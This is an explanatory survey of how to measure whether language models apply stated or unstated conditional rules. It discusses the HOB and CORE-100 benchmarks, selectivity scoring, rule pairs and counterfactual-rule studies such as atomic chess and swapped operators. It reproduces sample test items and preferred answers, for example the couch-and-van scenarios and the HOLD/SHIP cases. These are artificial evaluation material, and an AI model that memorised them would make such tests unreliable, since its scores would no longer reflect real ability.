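The requirements in their test are unstated. The question does not include the fact that the car must be at the car wash, so the model has to notice this condition before it can follow it, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. A stated rule such as "if the job needs the car to be there, answer DRIVE; otherwise answer WALK" would largely remove the difficulty of noticing the condition. Whether or not the rule is stated, the tester writes one version in which the condition holds and another in which it does not, and checks whether the answer changes.

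### Why most HOB rewrites were not minimal pairs

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the first of the two test sets in *The Model Says Walk*, has 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with an unstated constraint. Another 141 are rewrites that remove the constraint. The remaining prompts vary the strength of the cue, give hints about the constraint, or serve as controls without a conflict.

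Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. On average, 84% of answers were correct when the constraint was present and 74% when it was absent. The rewrites changed too much for this gap to show that models often apply a constraint where it does not belong. For example, one original prompt is about washing a car before a road trip, while its rewrite is about collecting a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. The errand, the reason for it and much of the wording differ, and any of these changes could explain why a model does worse on the rewrite.

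Li and colleagues audited 100 such pairs. Thirteen met the criterion for length (within two words of each other), seven met the criterion for character similarity (at least 0.80, where 1 means identical), and four met both. The average difference in length was ten words. Some of the HOB variants meant to state the constraint also changed the question. In the car-wash family, the "explicit" prompt asks how to get the car to the car wash, which nearly reveals the answer.

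### Building CORE-100

The second set, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in four versions. In an invented example, the two possible answers are "carry it" and "rent a van".

| Version | Text | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | I am taking a couch to a friend five minutes away. | rent a van |
| Removed | I am taking a cushion to a friend five minutes away. | carry it |
| Explicit | The Active text, plus "The couch is much too heavy to carry." | rent a van |
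| SalienceControl | The Active text, plus "The couch is a dark shade of green." | rent a van |

Renting a van is the constraint-heavy answer, meaning it makes sense only because of the constraint. The Active and Removed versions form the fact pair. The Explicit version adds the missing fact, and SalienceControl adds a clause of similar length and grammar that is irrelevant to the choice. If Explicit improved the answers and SalienceControl did not, the improvement would come from what the added clause says rather than from simply having an extra clause.

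The construction rules allowed only one causal change between the Active and Removed versions. The goal, the available answers and the format had to stay the same, and the two texts had to meet both criteria that most HOB rewrites failed. Each scenario listed its answers in the same order in every version, so a model that always picked the first option would give the same answer to both members of a pair. Across scenarios, the constraint-heavy answer came first 43 times and second 57 times.

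Two versions of a scenario can be worded similarly and still differ in more than one fact, or have the same correct answer. To check for this, the researchers recruited 22 people who had not written the paper. Twenty chose answers and rated the texts. Five people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. The other two recruits compared the Active and Removed texts side by side.

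A scenario entered the set only if at least four of the five raters preferred the constraint-heavy answer in Active and at least four preferred the other answer in Removed. Both auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed, and the texts had to meet a minimum standard of naturalness. In the first round, 54 of 100 scenarios passed. Two more rounds of repairs and new candidates added 28 and then 18 scenarios.

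Of 141 candidates, the researchers dropped 24 for specific reasons and another 17 that failed the last round. HOB's car-wash scenario was among those that failed again after the one rewrite the rules allowed. Other candidates had doubtful constraints. One assumed that a jewelry store cannot replace a watch battery, although many can, and another assumed that household bleach is useless in a swimming pool. One scenario included the option of deploying software without testing it, and no small change could make people prefer that option.

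A stated rule would prevent many of these disputes because it determines the answer. Under the rule "If the item is on the restricted list, rent a van," the answer does not depend on how strong anyone thinks the customer is. The tester still has to check that the edit makes the condition clearly true or false and changes nothing else that matters.

Li and colleagues froze each batch of scenarios before giving it to the models they were evaluating. They recorded a hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them, and registered their analysis plan in advance. These steps prevent researchers from dropping inconvenient items after seeing the results. Seventeen of the final scenarios had appeared in an earlier design pilot, but the main pattern remained when the researchers left them out.

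### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Let p_A be the proportion of Active items on which a model gives the constraint-heavy answer, and p_R the proportion of Removed items on which it gives that same answer. Ideally p_A is 1 and p_R is 0. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

The rates of over-application (OA) and under-application (UA) can be written in the same terms:

OA = p_R and UA = 1 − p_A

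Balanced accuracy, which the paper abbreviates as SBA, is the average of the accuracies on the two versions. Accuracy on Removed items is 1 − p_R, so

SBA = [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

A model that always gives the constraint-heavy answer has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but it would get a perfect score on a test with only Active items. A model that guesses at random between the two answers also has a selectivity of 0. The over-application and under-application rates distinguish the two models. They are 1 and 0 for the first model and about 0.5 each for the second.

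The difference between the Active score and balanced accuracy follows from the definitions:

p_A − SBA = p_A − [p_A + 1 − p_R] / 2

= [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

= (OA − UA) / 2

An Active-only test therefore overstates a model's balanced accuracy when the model over-applies the constraint more often than it under-applies it, and understates balanced accuracy when under-application is more common. If the two rates are equal, the scores match, even if the model makes many mistakes of both kinds.

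Claude Opus 4.6 gave the constraint-heavy answer on every Active trial (p_A = 1.00) and on 18% of Removed trials (p_R = 0.18). Its selectivity is 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. The Active score is 0.09 higher than the balanced accuracy, which is half the difference between the error rates on Removed trials (0.18) and Active trials (0).

To apply the same measures to the HOLD/SHIP rule, suppose a model answers HOLD for 96 of 100 orders totaling 820 from unverified customers, and for 30 of the same 100 orders after the customer's status changes to verified. Its selectivity for verification is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66. Measuring its selectivity for the total requires a separate set of pairs. Averaging the two selectivities could hide the fact that the model ignores one condition.

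### How ten models did

Li and colleagues collected answers from ten models in July 2026, with seven samples per prompt. The figures below are sorted by selectivity, which gives the same ranking as balanced accuracy.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by p_A | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
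| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
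| *Human raters* | *0.965* | *0.098* | *0.867* | | |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it under-applied them, so the Active score was too high for all ten. The excess ranged from about 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.11 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain the order of models a point or two apart, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between the strongest models and Llama 4 Scout.

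DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. But the human figures come from the same ratings used to choose the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed, so a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistakes on the same scenarios rather than erring at random. It was right in all seven samples on 95% of all 400 prompts, and lowering the requirement to five correct samples did not raise that figure. Going by its most frequent answer to each prompt, it switched correctly on 81 of the 100 pairs and gave the constraint-heavy answer to both versions of the other 19. Llama 4 Scout switched correctly on 41 pairs, gave the constraint-heavy answer twice on 39 and the tempting answer twice on 19, and switched in the wrong direction on the remaining pair.

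Over-application in CORE-100 is sometimes a mild mistake. Renting a van to move a cushion is wasteful, but it works, and a cautious adviser might defend the choice. A stated rule leaves less room for this defense, because if the customer is verified, HOLD is wrong however cautious it is.

The two kinds of error also depended differently on the type of constraint. The following figures combine all ten models:

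| Constraint | Example | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 0.729 | 0.188 |
| Capability | a person cannot carry a sofa | 0.923 | 0.206 |
| Validity | a car with a flat tire is not fit to drive | 0.995 | 0.215 |
| Scope | a shop does not offer the service | 0.996 | 0.214 |
| Procedure | the store has already closed | 0.997 | 0.280 |

Over-application was roughly equally common in every group, but under-application was concentrated in scenarios like the original car-wash question. When the errand was to get new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave the constraint-heavy answer on only 47% of Active trials involving presence, but on all Active trials in the other four groups. An overall score for GPT-5.4 would hide this difference.

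Stating the missing fact helped the models that had overlooked it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, the Explicit clause raised accuracy by 0.11 for Qwen3-32B, 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout. No other model gained more than 0.07. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the gains came from the Explicit clause's content. The Removed version had no matching clause, such as "The cushion is light enough to carry", so these gains do not show whether stating the relevant fact makes models more selective. A test of a stated rule can supply the fact in both versions.

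The quality of the pairs may also affect which kind of error seems more common. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B was right on 71% of trials when the constraint was present and 87% when it was absent, which looked like under-application. On CORE-100 the figures were 87% and 76%, so over-application was more common. The two sets also differ in answer format and grading, so this reversal cannot be attributed entirely to the looser pairs.

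### Prompting fixes under paired scoring

A prompt that makes a model consider hidden requirements may improve its judgment, or it may make the model give the constraint-heavy answer more often regardless of the facts. Either change would raise the Active score. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues calculated the change in selectivity, which is the change in p_A minus the change in p_R.

They tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a clear improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07). Six of the twelve estimated changes were negative.

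Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's Active score by only 0.004 but its over-application by 0.049. The prompt would have looked harmless in an Active-only test. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's over-application by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its Active score fell by only 0.003. The model often answered as if the imagined obstacle were real.

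The same condition-listing prompt had produced much better overall results on HOB. When a prompt counted as passed only if all ten answers were correct, GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a hidden constraint. Its overall gain came from the constraint-removed prompts, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so only Llama 4 Scout's overall score was misleading in this way. The differences between HOB and CORE-100 make it impossible to say exactly why GPT-5.4's improvement disappeared on CORE-100.

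*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a companion study, reports far greater harm from prompting. The study applied the same four kinds of instruction to ten models, using an earlier set of 100 scenarios from HOB. In all 40 combinations of model and instruction, the gap between Active and Removed accuracy moved toward over-application, by 0.28 to 0.65. However, a language model graded those answers, and such graders can themselves apply a constraint where it does not hold. The CORE-100 results are more reliable on this point because a simple program recorded which of the two options the model chose.

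Each instruction had only one wording, and the CORE-100 comparison included only four models, so other prompts might work better. Anyone testing a new prompt on a conditional rule should run it on both members of each pair and report the two error rates separately.

### Instructions that should change nothing

Over-application also matters when the condition is stated. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, took multiple-choice questions from five existing datasets and added instructions about how to print the answer. One instruction was to add 1 to the correct answer if it is a number, and otherwise to print it unchanged. If the correct answer is "none of these", the condition fails and the instruction should not change the output.

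The researchers compared these cases with a baseline in which the models only had to print the text of the correct answer. Models of every size did worse with the inapplicable instruction, usually by 5% to 20%. For most of these instructions, the drop was 5% to 10% for the Llama models and 20% to 30% for the Phi and Qwen models. The strongest models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, dropped by 10% to 15%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

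When the answer was a number, instructions to reverse it or change its capitalization caused much larger drops, of 55% to 75% for many models. Some of these instructions could still affect the answer, though, because a number with two or more digits can be reversed.

Murthy and colleagues show that an instruction can lower a model's score even when its condition is false, but a lower score does not prove that the model applied the instruction. A model that fails to print "none of these" may have chosen the wrong option, printed the option's letter instead of its text, or stopped before giving a final answer. It is also unclear what a model would print if it tried to add one to "none of these". Comparing the questions with numerical answers to those with textual answers would not isolate the effect of the condition, because the questions themselves are different.

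A fact pair can show whether a model under-applies or over-applies a rule. Suppose the rule is "if the winning number is over 50, add one to it; otherwise copy it", and the two versions give the winning number as 74 and 47. The correct answers are 75 and 47. A model that under-applies the rule answers 74 to the first version, and one that over-applies it answers 48 to the second. Any other number points to a different problem, such as an arithmetic or reading mistake.

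## Changing the rule while the facts stay the same

A model can pass every fact pair without using the rule in its prompt. Suppose a model saw thousands of payment policies during training, and nearly all of them required denying late requests. It will release payments requested on time and deny those requested late. It gets both members of each fact pair right, but it would give the same answers if the prompt contained no policy.

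One result in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* leaves this possibility open. The researchers trained a small model that scores a list of candidate actions rather than writing text. The training used pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether a request was past its deadline, and the candidates always included the tempting wrong action. Before this training, the model got both situations right in 30% of 150 new pairs. Afterward, it got both right in 98.7% of pairs, and in 100% when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. A copy trained on unrelated data got both right in 29%.

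The model also did well on some tasks that its training had not covered. It chose the right action at least 99% of the time on reworded rules and every time on a new type of rule with several conditions. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 73% on rules that combined an exception with a threshold, and from 64% to 73% on rules with an order of precedence. Memorizing particular sentences could not produce these gains.

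Even so, the researchers decline to call this rule-following. In every pair the situation changed and the policy did not, so the model may have learned a procedure that suits this family of policies, such as "if something is past a limit, pick the restrictive action". They also found no convincing gain on real policies written by people. To settle the question, they propose an experiment that keeps the facts and the candidate actions fixed, changes only the stated rule so that the correct action changes, and compares the results with prompts in which the rule is missing or shuffled. They had not run it by September 2026.

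### Rule pairs

A rule pair is two items with the same facts but different rules, so that the correct answer flips. In the payment example, the original policy might be to release payments unless the request is late, and the changed policy to deny payments unless the request is late. The correct answer for a late request is to deny it under the original policy and release it under the changed one. A model that has only learned to deny late requests will deny it under both policies.

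A heuristic that uses only the facts fails a rule pair, just as one that doesn't use the changed fact fails a fact pair. A model that learned the correct rule in training and applies it regardless of the prompt therefore fails a rule pair too.

The original HOLD/SHIP rule is "If the total is over 500 and the customer is not verified, answer HOLD; otherwise answer SHIP." The table shows how four models would answer under this rule and three altered versions, given the same order for 820 from an unverified customer. Wrong answers are in bold.

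| What the model uses | Original rule | HOLD and SHIP swapped | 500 changed to 1,000 | "Not verified" changed to "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated rule | HOLD | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP |
| A memorized policy of holding large orders from unverified customers | HOLD | **HOLD** | **HOLD** | **HOLD** |
| Whichever answer the rule names first | HOLD | SHIP | **HOLD** | **HOLD** |
| The stated threshold and answers, but not the customer's status | HOLD | SHIP | SHIP | **HOLD** |

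Swapping the answers is the simplest change, and it flips the gold answer for all eight kinds of order. It exposes every model that ignores the text of the rule, but a model can still pass by relying on which answer the rule names first, without checking the condition. Moving the threshold detects this shortcut because the answer words stay in the same place. It flips fewer gold answers, though. An order totaling 140 is shipped whether the threshold is 500 or 1,000, so only totals between the two thresholds are useful.

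The correct answer is SHIP under all three altered rules in the table, so a model that answered SHIP whenever a rule looked unusual would seem to follow all of them. A tester therefore also needs changes that turn the correct answer from SHIP to HOLD. An order for 140 from an unverified customer should ship under the original rule, but not if the threshold falls to 100. Changes that should make no difference also help. Raising the threshold from 500 to 600 leaves the answer for an 820 order at HOLD, so a model that switches to SHIP is reacting to the change itself.

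Combining a fact pair with a rule pair gives four items. With the answers swapped, they look like this:

| | Customer not verified (total 820) | Customer verified (total 820) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | HOLD | SHIP |
| Answers swapped | SHIP | HOLD |

A model that uses only the facts or only the wording of the rule gets exactly two of the four right, however it uses that information. To get all four right, a model has to combine the customer's status with the rule it is given.

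### Deleting and shuffling the rule

A deleted-rule baseline gives the model the same orders and the same two possible answers, but no rule. It shows how often a model would reach the gold answer anyway. Suppose a model answers HOLD to 96 of 100 large orders from unverified customers under the original rule, to 70 with no rule, and to 60 after the tester swaps the answers. With the original rule alone, the model would seem to follow instructions 96% of the time. The effect of the rule, like selectivity, is the difference between the HOLD rates when HOLD is right and when it is wrong:

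0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36

The deleted-rule figure helps explain why this is well below 1. The model holds 70% of such orders without being told to, and a rule requiring the opposite only lowers that to 60%.

Deleting the rule also shortens the prompt and leaves the task undefined, and either change could affect the answers. A shuffled-rule baseline avoids both problems. The tester can reassign the rules to items at random, so that every prompt still contains a complete rule, but often the wrong one, and then score the answers against the gold answers for the original rules. If half the rules require HOLD for a given order and half require SHIP, a model that follows whatever rule it sees will match the original gold answer about half the time. A model that ignores the rule will score as well as it did before the shuffle. A large drop in score therefore suggests that the model is using the rule.

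The deleted-rule comparison can still mislead if the rule acts as a reminder. A model might see the words "not verified" in the prompt, recall what it knows about fraud, and hold the order for that reason. Removing the rule would then lower its score even though it never applied the rule as written. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised this problem after comparing models with and without a relevant rule on the six reasoning tasks in the RuleBench benchmark. The rule usually helped a great deal, but it helped less on commonsense questions, which the models could often answer from what they already knew. The researchers had to write false rules to find out whether the models were applying the rules or only being reminded by them.

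### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

For four of the tasks, Sun and colleagues replaced each rule's conclusion with a random wrong answer and counted that answer as correct. For example, the rule that a father's brother is an uncle might become the rule that he is a grandson. A model that uses the rule only as a reminder of what it already knows will still answer "uncle".

The table gives the accuracy of three OpenAI models when the prompt contained only the relevant rule. The number before the arrow is for true rules and the number after it is for false ones.

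| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify harmful text | 99.7% → 100% | 100% → 12.9% | 99.7% → 8.2% |
| Work out a family relationship | 95.5% → 98.5% | 82.7% → 78.7% | 81.2% → 37.5% |
| Draw a commonsense conclusion | 97.1% → 81.7% | 98.6% → 86.5% | 88.7% → 86.9% |
| Name the criminal charge | 99.4% → 97.1% | 99.4% → 99.4% | 98.2% → 97.1% |

Most scores fell, as they did for the four open models in the study, but the drops vary so much that a single cause is unlikely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three, easily followed false rules about harmful text, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always failed to. Adding two irrelevant rules to the prompt, which should have made the task harder, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on harmful text from 12.9% to 77.6% and GPT-4o's from 8.2% to 68.4%, so both models could evidently give the required answers. The scoring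 may have contributed to the low figures, because the program took the last category in a reply as the answer. It would have marked a reply wrong if the model gave the rule's answer and then mentioned the usual category.

Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose one of several rules before applying it, which let them distinguish two kinds of failure. In a triggering error, the model picks a rule that does not apply, and in an execution error, it picks the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion. Triggering errors were common on family relationships and criminal charges, where the conditions are long, while execution errors were common on harmful text and commonsense questions, where the conditions are easy to recognize but the false conclusions are strange.

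An earlier study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), changed the rules of whole activities. It treats a task as a function *f*_w(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions under which the task takes place. A fact pair changes *x*, while a rule pair changes *w*. For ordinary addition, *w* includes the assumption that numbers are in base 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine, so 14 + 26 is 41 instead of 40. A sum such as 12 + 34 can't show which base a model used, because neither column adds up to nine or more and the answer is 46 in both bases.

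Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. They asked models to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to find notes in well-known melodies after a change of key. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, all long since replaced. They usually did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers tested separately whether the models understood the instructions, and the gaps were often too large for misunderstanding to explain.

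The models did better under conditions that are more common in writing. They added more accurately in base 8 and base 16, which programmers use, than in base 9 and base 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. GPT-4 handled the most popular alternative guitar tuning better than the other altered tunings. Practice with a particular system would explain this pattern better than a general ability to apply whatever rule the prompt states. Still, models that did better under normal conditions usually did better under changed ones too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can combine general reasoning with memorized procedures.

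The researchers acknowledge that a changed rule may make the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and base 9 sums tend to be longer. A musician asked for the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that does worse under a new rule may therefore be falling back on the old rule or making mistakes because the new one is harder to carry out.

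### Swapped operators and new symbols

Comparing two kinds of changed rule can help separate these explanations. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench that makes this comparison with computer programs. The prompt contains a program in a small version of the language C and formal rules that define what every symbol does. The model has to work out the final values of the variables.

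There are three versions of the rules:

| Version | Example | Correct result | Result from the usual meaning of the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 + 3, where + means add | 13 | 13 |
| Swapped operators | 10 + 3, where + means subtract | 7 | 13 |
| New symbols | 10 ◊ 3, where ◊ means add | 13 | none |

The swapped version exchanges plus with minus, "less than" with "greater than", "and" with "or", and several other pairs. The version with new symbols replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in training data. (The diamond above is a stand-in.)

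The model needs the supplied definitions in both altered versions, but a familiar meaning competes with them only in the swapped version. If a model simply finds new definitions hard to use, it should do badly on both, whereas if old meanings interfere, it should do worse with swapped operators. The new symbols also make the programs longer, with a median of 142 tokens (the chunks into which models divide text) against 81 for the short programs. That should make the version with new symbols harder, so a lower score on swapped operators is stronger evidence that old meanings interfere. However, a model may be able to guess from an unknown symbol's position that it assigns a value to a variable, and nothing comparable helps with swapped operators.

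The researchers tested 11 models. The table shows results for six of them on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, with rules in a notation that breaks execution into very small steps. Each figure is the percentage of programs for which the model gave the correct final values.

| Model | No rules, standard meanings | Standard rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
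| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DS-Qwen 32B (a DeepSeek variant) | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |

The column without rules is a deleted-rule baseline. GPT-5-mini got every program right without being given any rules, so high scores under the standard rules are weak evidence that a model is using them. The main result is the gap between the last two columns. QwQ 32B applied unfamiliar definitions to unfamiliar symbols correctly 86% of the time, but scored only 7% when the symbols already meant something else. Those old meanings explain the difference much better than unfamiliarity does. The study's abstract gives the drops as up to 40 to 60 percentage points, but some drops in its tables are far larger, including DS-Qwen 32B's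 fall from 95% to 3%.

The models could apparently read the rules. Before the main test, the researchers asked them to match each formal rule to one of five plain-English descriptions. Most models were close to perfect, even on the swapped rules.

The notation used for the rules affected the scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a second notation, called K, which uses fewer and larger steps, QwQ 32B's score with swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A poor result in one notation therefore does not show that a model cannot set aside the operators' usual meanings.

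Step-by-step reasoning helped only when the symbols kept their usual meanings or were new and had none. Under standard rules in the K notation, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75%, and with new symbols from 12% to 56%. With swapped operators, the score went from 4% to 3%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to apply a definition, but also more chances to revert to a symbol's usual meaning, such as reading a plus sign as addition.

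Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected by the old meanings on short programs. It did much worse on randomly generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones. On the generated programs, its accuracy in the small-step notation was 69% under standard rules, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with new symbols. Most of the drop also occurred with the new symbols, so the difficulty of tracking unfamiliar definitions seems to have mattered more on these programs than interference from old ones. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

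To check whether the operators' usual meanings cause the low scores with swapped operators, a tester could count the wrong answers that match those meanings, such as 13 for "10 + 3".

The same design works for the HOLD/SHIP rule. In the version with swapped answers, the model has to ship suspicious orders, which sounds wrong. A tester can write a third version with invented words: "If the total is over 500 and the customer is not verified, answer DAX; otherwise answer WUG." If a model does well on this version but badly on the swapped one, the usual meanings of HOLD and SHIP are probably interfering. If it does badly on both, it probably has trouble with the condition itself or with using new labels.

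### Choosing positions where two sets of rules disagree

Chess lets researchers study a changed rule in positions where they can measure how good or bad each move is. Atomic chess uses the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but a capture sets off an explosion that also removes neighboring pieces. A piece next to the king may help protect it in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess an opponent who captures that piece blows up the king and wins.

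Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from the website Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic games. In every position, the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Each model faced the same positions under both sets of rules, and the researchers measured how much its moves reduced its chance of winning. The average reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules.

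In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti use the term "variant divergence" for how much the two sets of rules differ on a position. They present it as a setting that a tester can raise or lower to control the difficulty. Many chess positions are agreement items, in which a good ordinary move is also a reasonable atomic one. Selecting positions was therefore essential, because comparing the models on unfiltered positions hid the effect.

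The models played far worse under atomic rules when the statement of the rule was removed (the deleted-rule baseline), so they were using the rule to some extent. A model that always played the best ordinary move would have blundered in all 200 positions, whether or not the rule was stated. More reasoning effort reduced the losses but did not close the gap.

The ratio of 2.1 to 4.6 probably reflects more than the pull from ordinary chess. Models have seen far fewer atomic games, so they would probably play atomic chess worse even if they never confused the two. The selection also guarantees that every position has a disastrous move under atomic rules, but not under ordinary rules, so the positions may be less forgiving in atomic chess. A fairer comparison would add positions in which the best atomic move is a blunder in ordinary chess.

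The models' written reasoning contains more direct evidence. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti describe a recurring pattern in which a model works out that a move is bad under the atomic rule and then plays it anyway. They call this "unpropagated refutation" because the model's conclusion doesn't affect its final choice. Ignorance of the rule cannot explain the mistake, since the system prompt contained the rule word for word and the model had applied it correctly to that move. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, they conclude that such models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to base their choice of move on it.

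A model could make this kind of mistake with much simpler rules. After the threshold rises to 1,000, it might write that 820 is below the threshold and still answer HOLD. A tester who scored only the explanation would count this as a success. It is better to score the final answer and record the explanation separately, since the explanation can show whether the model misjudged the condition or judged it correctly and then ignored it.

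### Instructions that oppose habits of answering

Training also gives models habits in how they answer, such as giving correct answers, commenting code and putting advice in lists. *Inverse IFEval* collects 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, whose instructions or content go against such habits. One prompt contains ten easy trivia questions and an instruction to get only five right. Another requires three sentences with one, two and three typos. Others require code without comments, or ten pieces of advice in a single paragraph.

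OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 22 models in 2025, with about 76% in each language. The lowest score in English was 30%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Models that reason before answering generally did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English, compared with 40% for the version without reasoning. The version without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary instructions with checkable results, but fifteenth on this one. How well a model follows ordinary instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it follows instructions that conflict with habit.

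Performance also depended heavily on which habit the instruction opposed. In English, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72% on writing code without comments and 0% on giving deliberately wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B scored 85% and 33% on the same two categories, while o3-mini scored 86% and 94%.

The benchmark does not pair each instruction with its opposite, so a low score can have several causes. Getting exactly five answers right out of ten requires counting and planning as well as giving wrong answers on purpose. One category asks multiple-choice questions with no correct option, so it tests whether the model notices the problem, not whether it follows an unusual instruction. Rule pairs would make the results easier to interpret. A tester could give the same ten questions twice, once with the instruction to answer all of them correctly and once to answer all of them incorrectly. Both versions require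 the same knowledge and no counting, so a large difference in scores would be better evidence that the habit of answering correctly causes the failures.

### Rules for invented languages

If patterns learned in training completely determined a model's output, the model could not follow a rule whose correct output looks like nothing in its training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing invented languages in plain English, without examples. For every rule, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3 both with and without reasoning.

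One set of prompts concerned letter pairs that are very rare in English. A model may use such pairs because the prompt tells it to, or just because they appear in the prompt. To separate these causes, the researchers compared three requests for a story of about 20 sentences. The first was for a story in ordinary English. The second added a list of rare pairs but still required ordinary English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and required the story to be in that language.

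The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the output, after the researchers had removed material such as explanations in English.

| Model | Ordinary story | List in the prompt, ordinary story | List in the prompt, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

The ordinary story works much like a deleted-rule baseline. The other two columns are close to a rule pair, because they contain the same unusual material but differ in the instruction about it. Seeing the list had a small effect on every model, but the instruction had a far larger effect on these three. The exception was Llama 3, whose uncleaned output contained hardly any rare pairs, even when the task was to write in the new language. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the two conditions in which it saw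 the list.

A second group of rules required the models to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In one version, the added verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Under this version, all the models chose verbs less similar in meaning to the main verb, although they tended to mark fewer verbs correctly. Copying from the prompt can't easily explain the drop in similarity, because the instruction described a relationship between words without supplying the words.

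Translation between invented systems was much harder. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the original system and the future tense in the new one, and a model had to apply about 15 such constraints together. Every model's output was closer to the answer key than random strings were, and some outputs matched the key exactly. In a more difficult task, the correct answer consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. The median similarity to the answer key, where 1 is the best possible score, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

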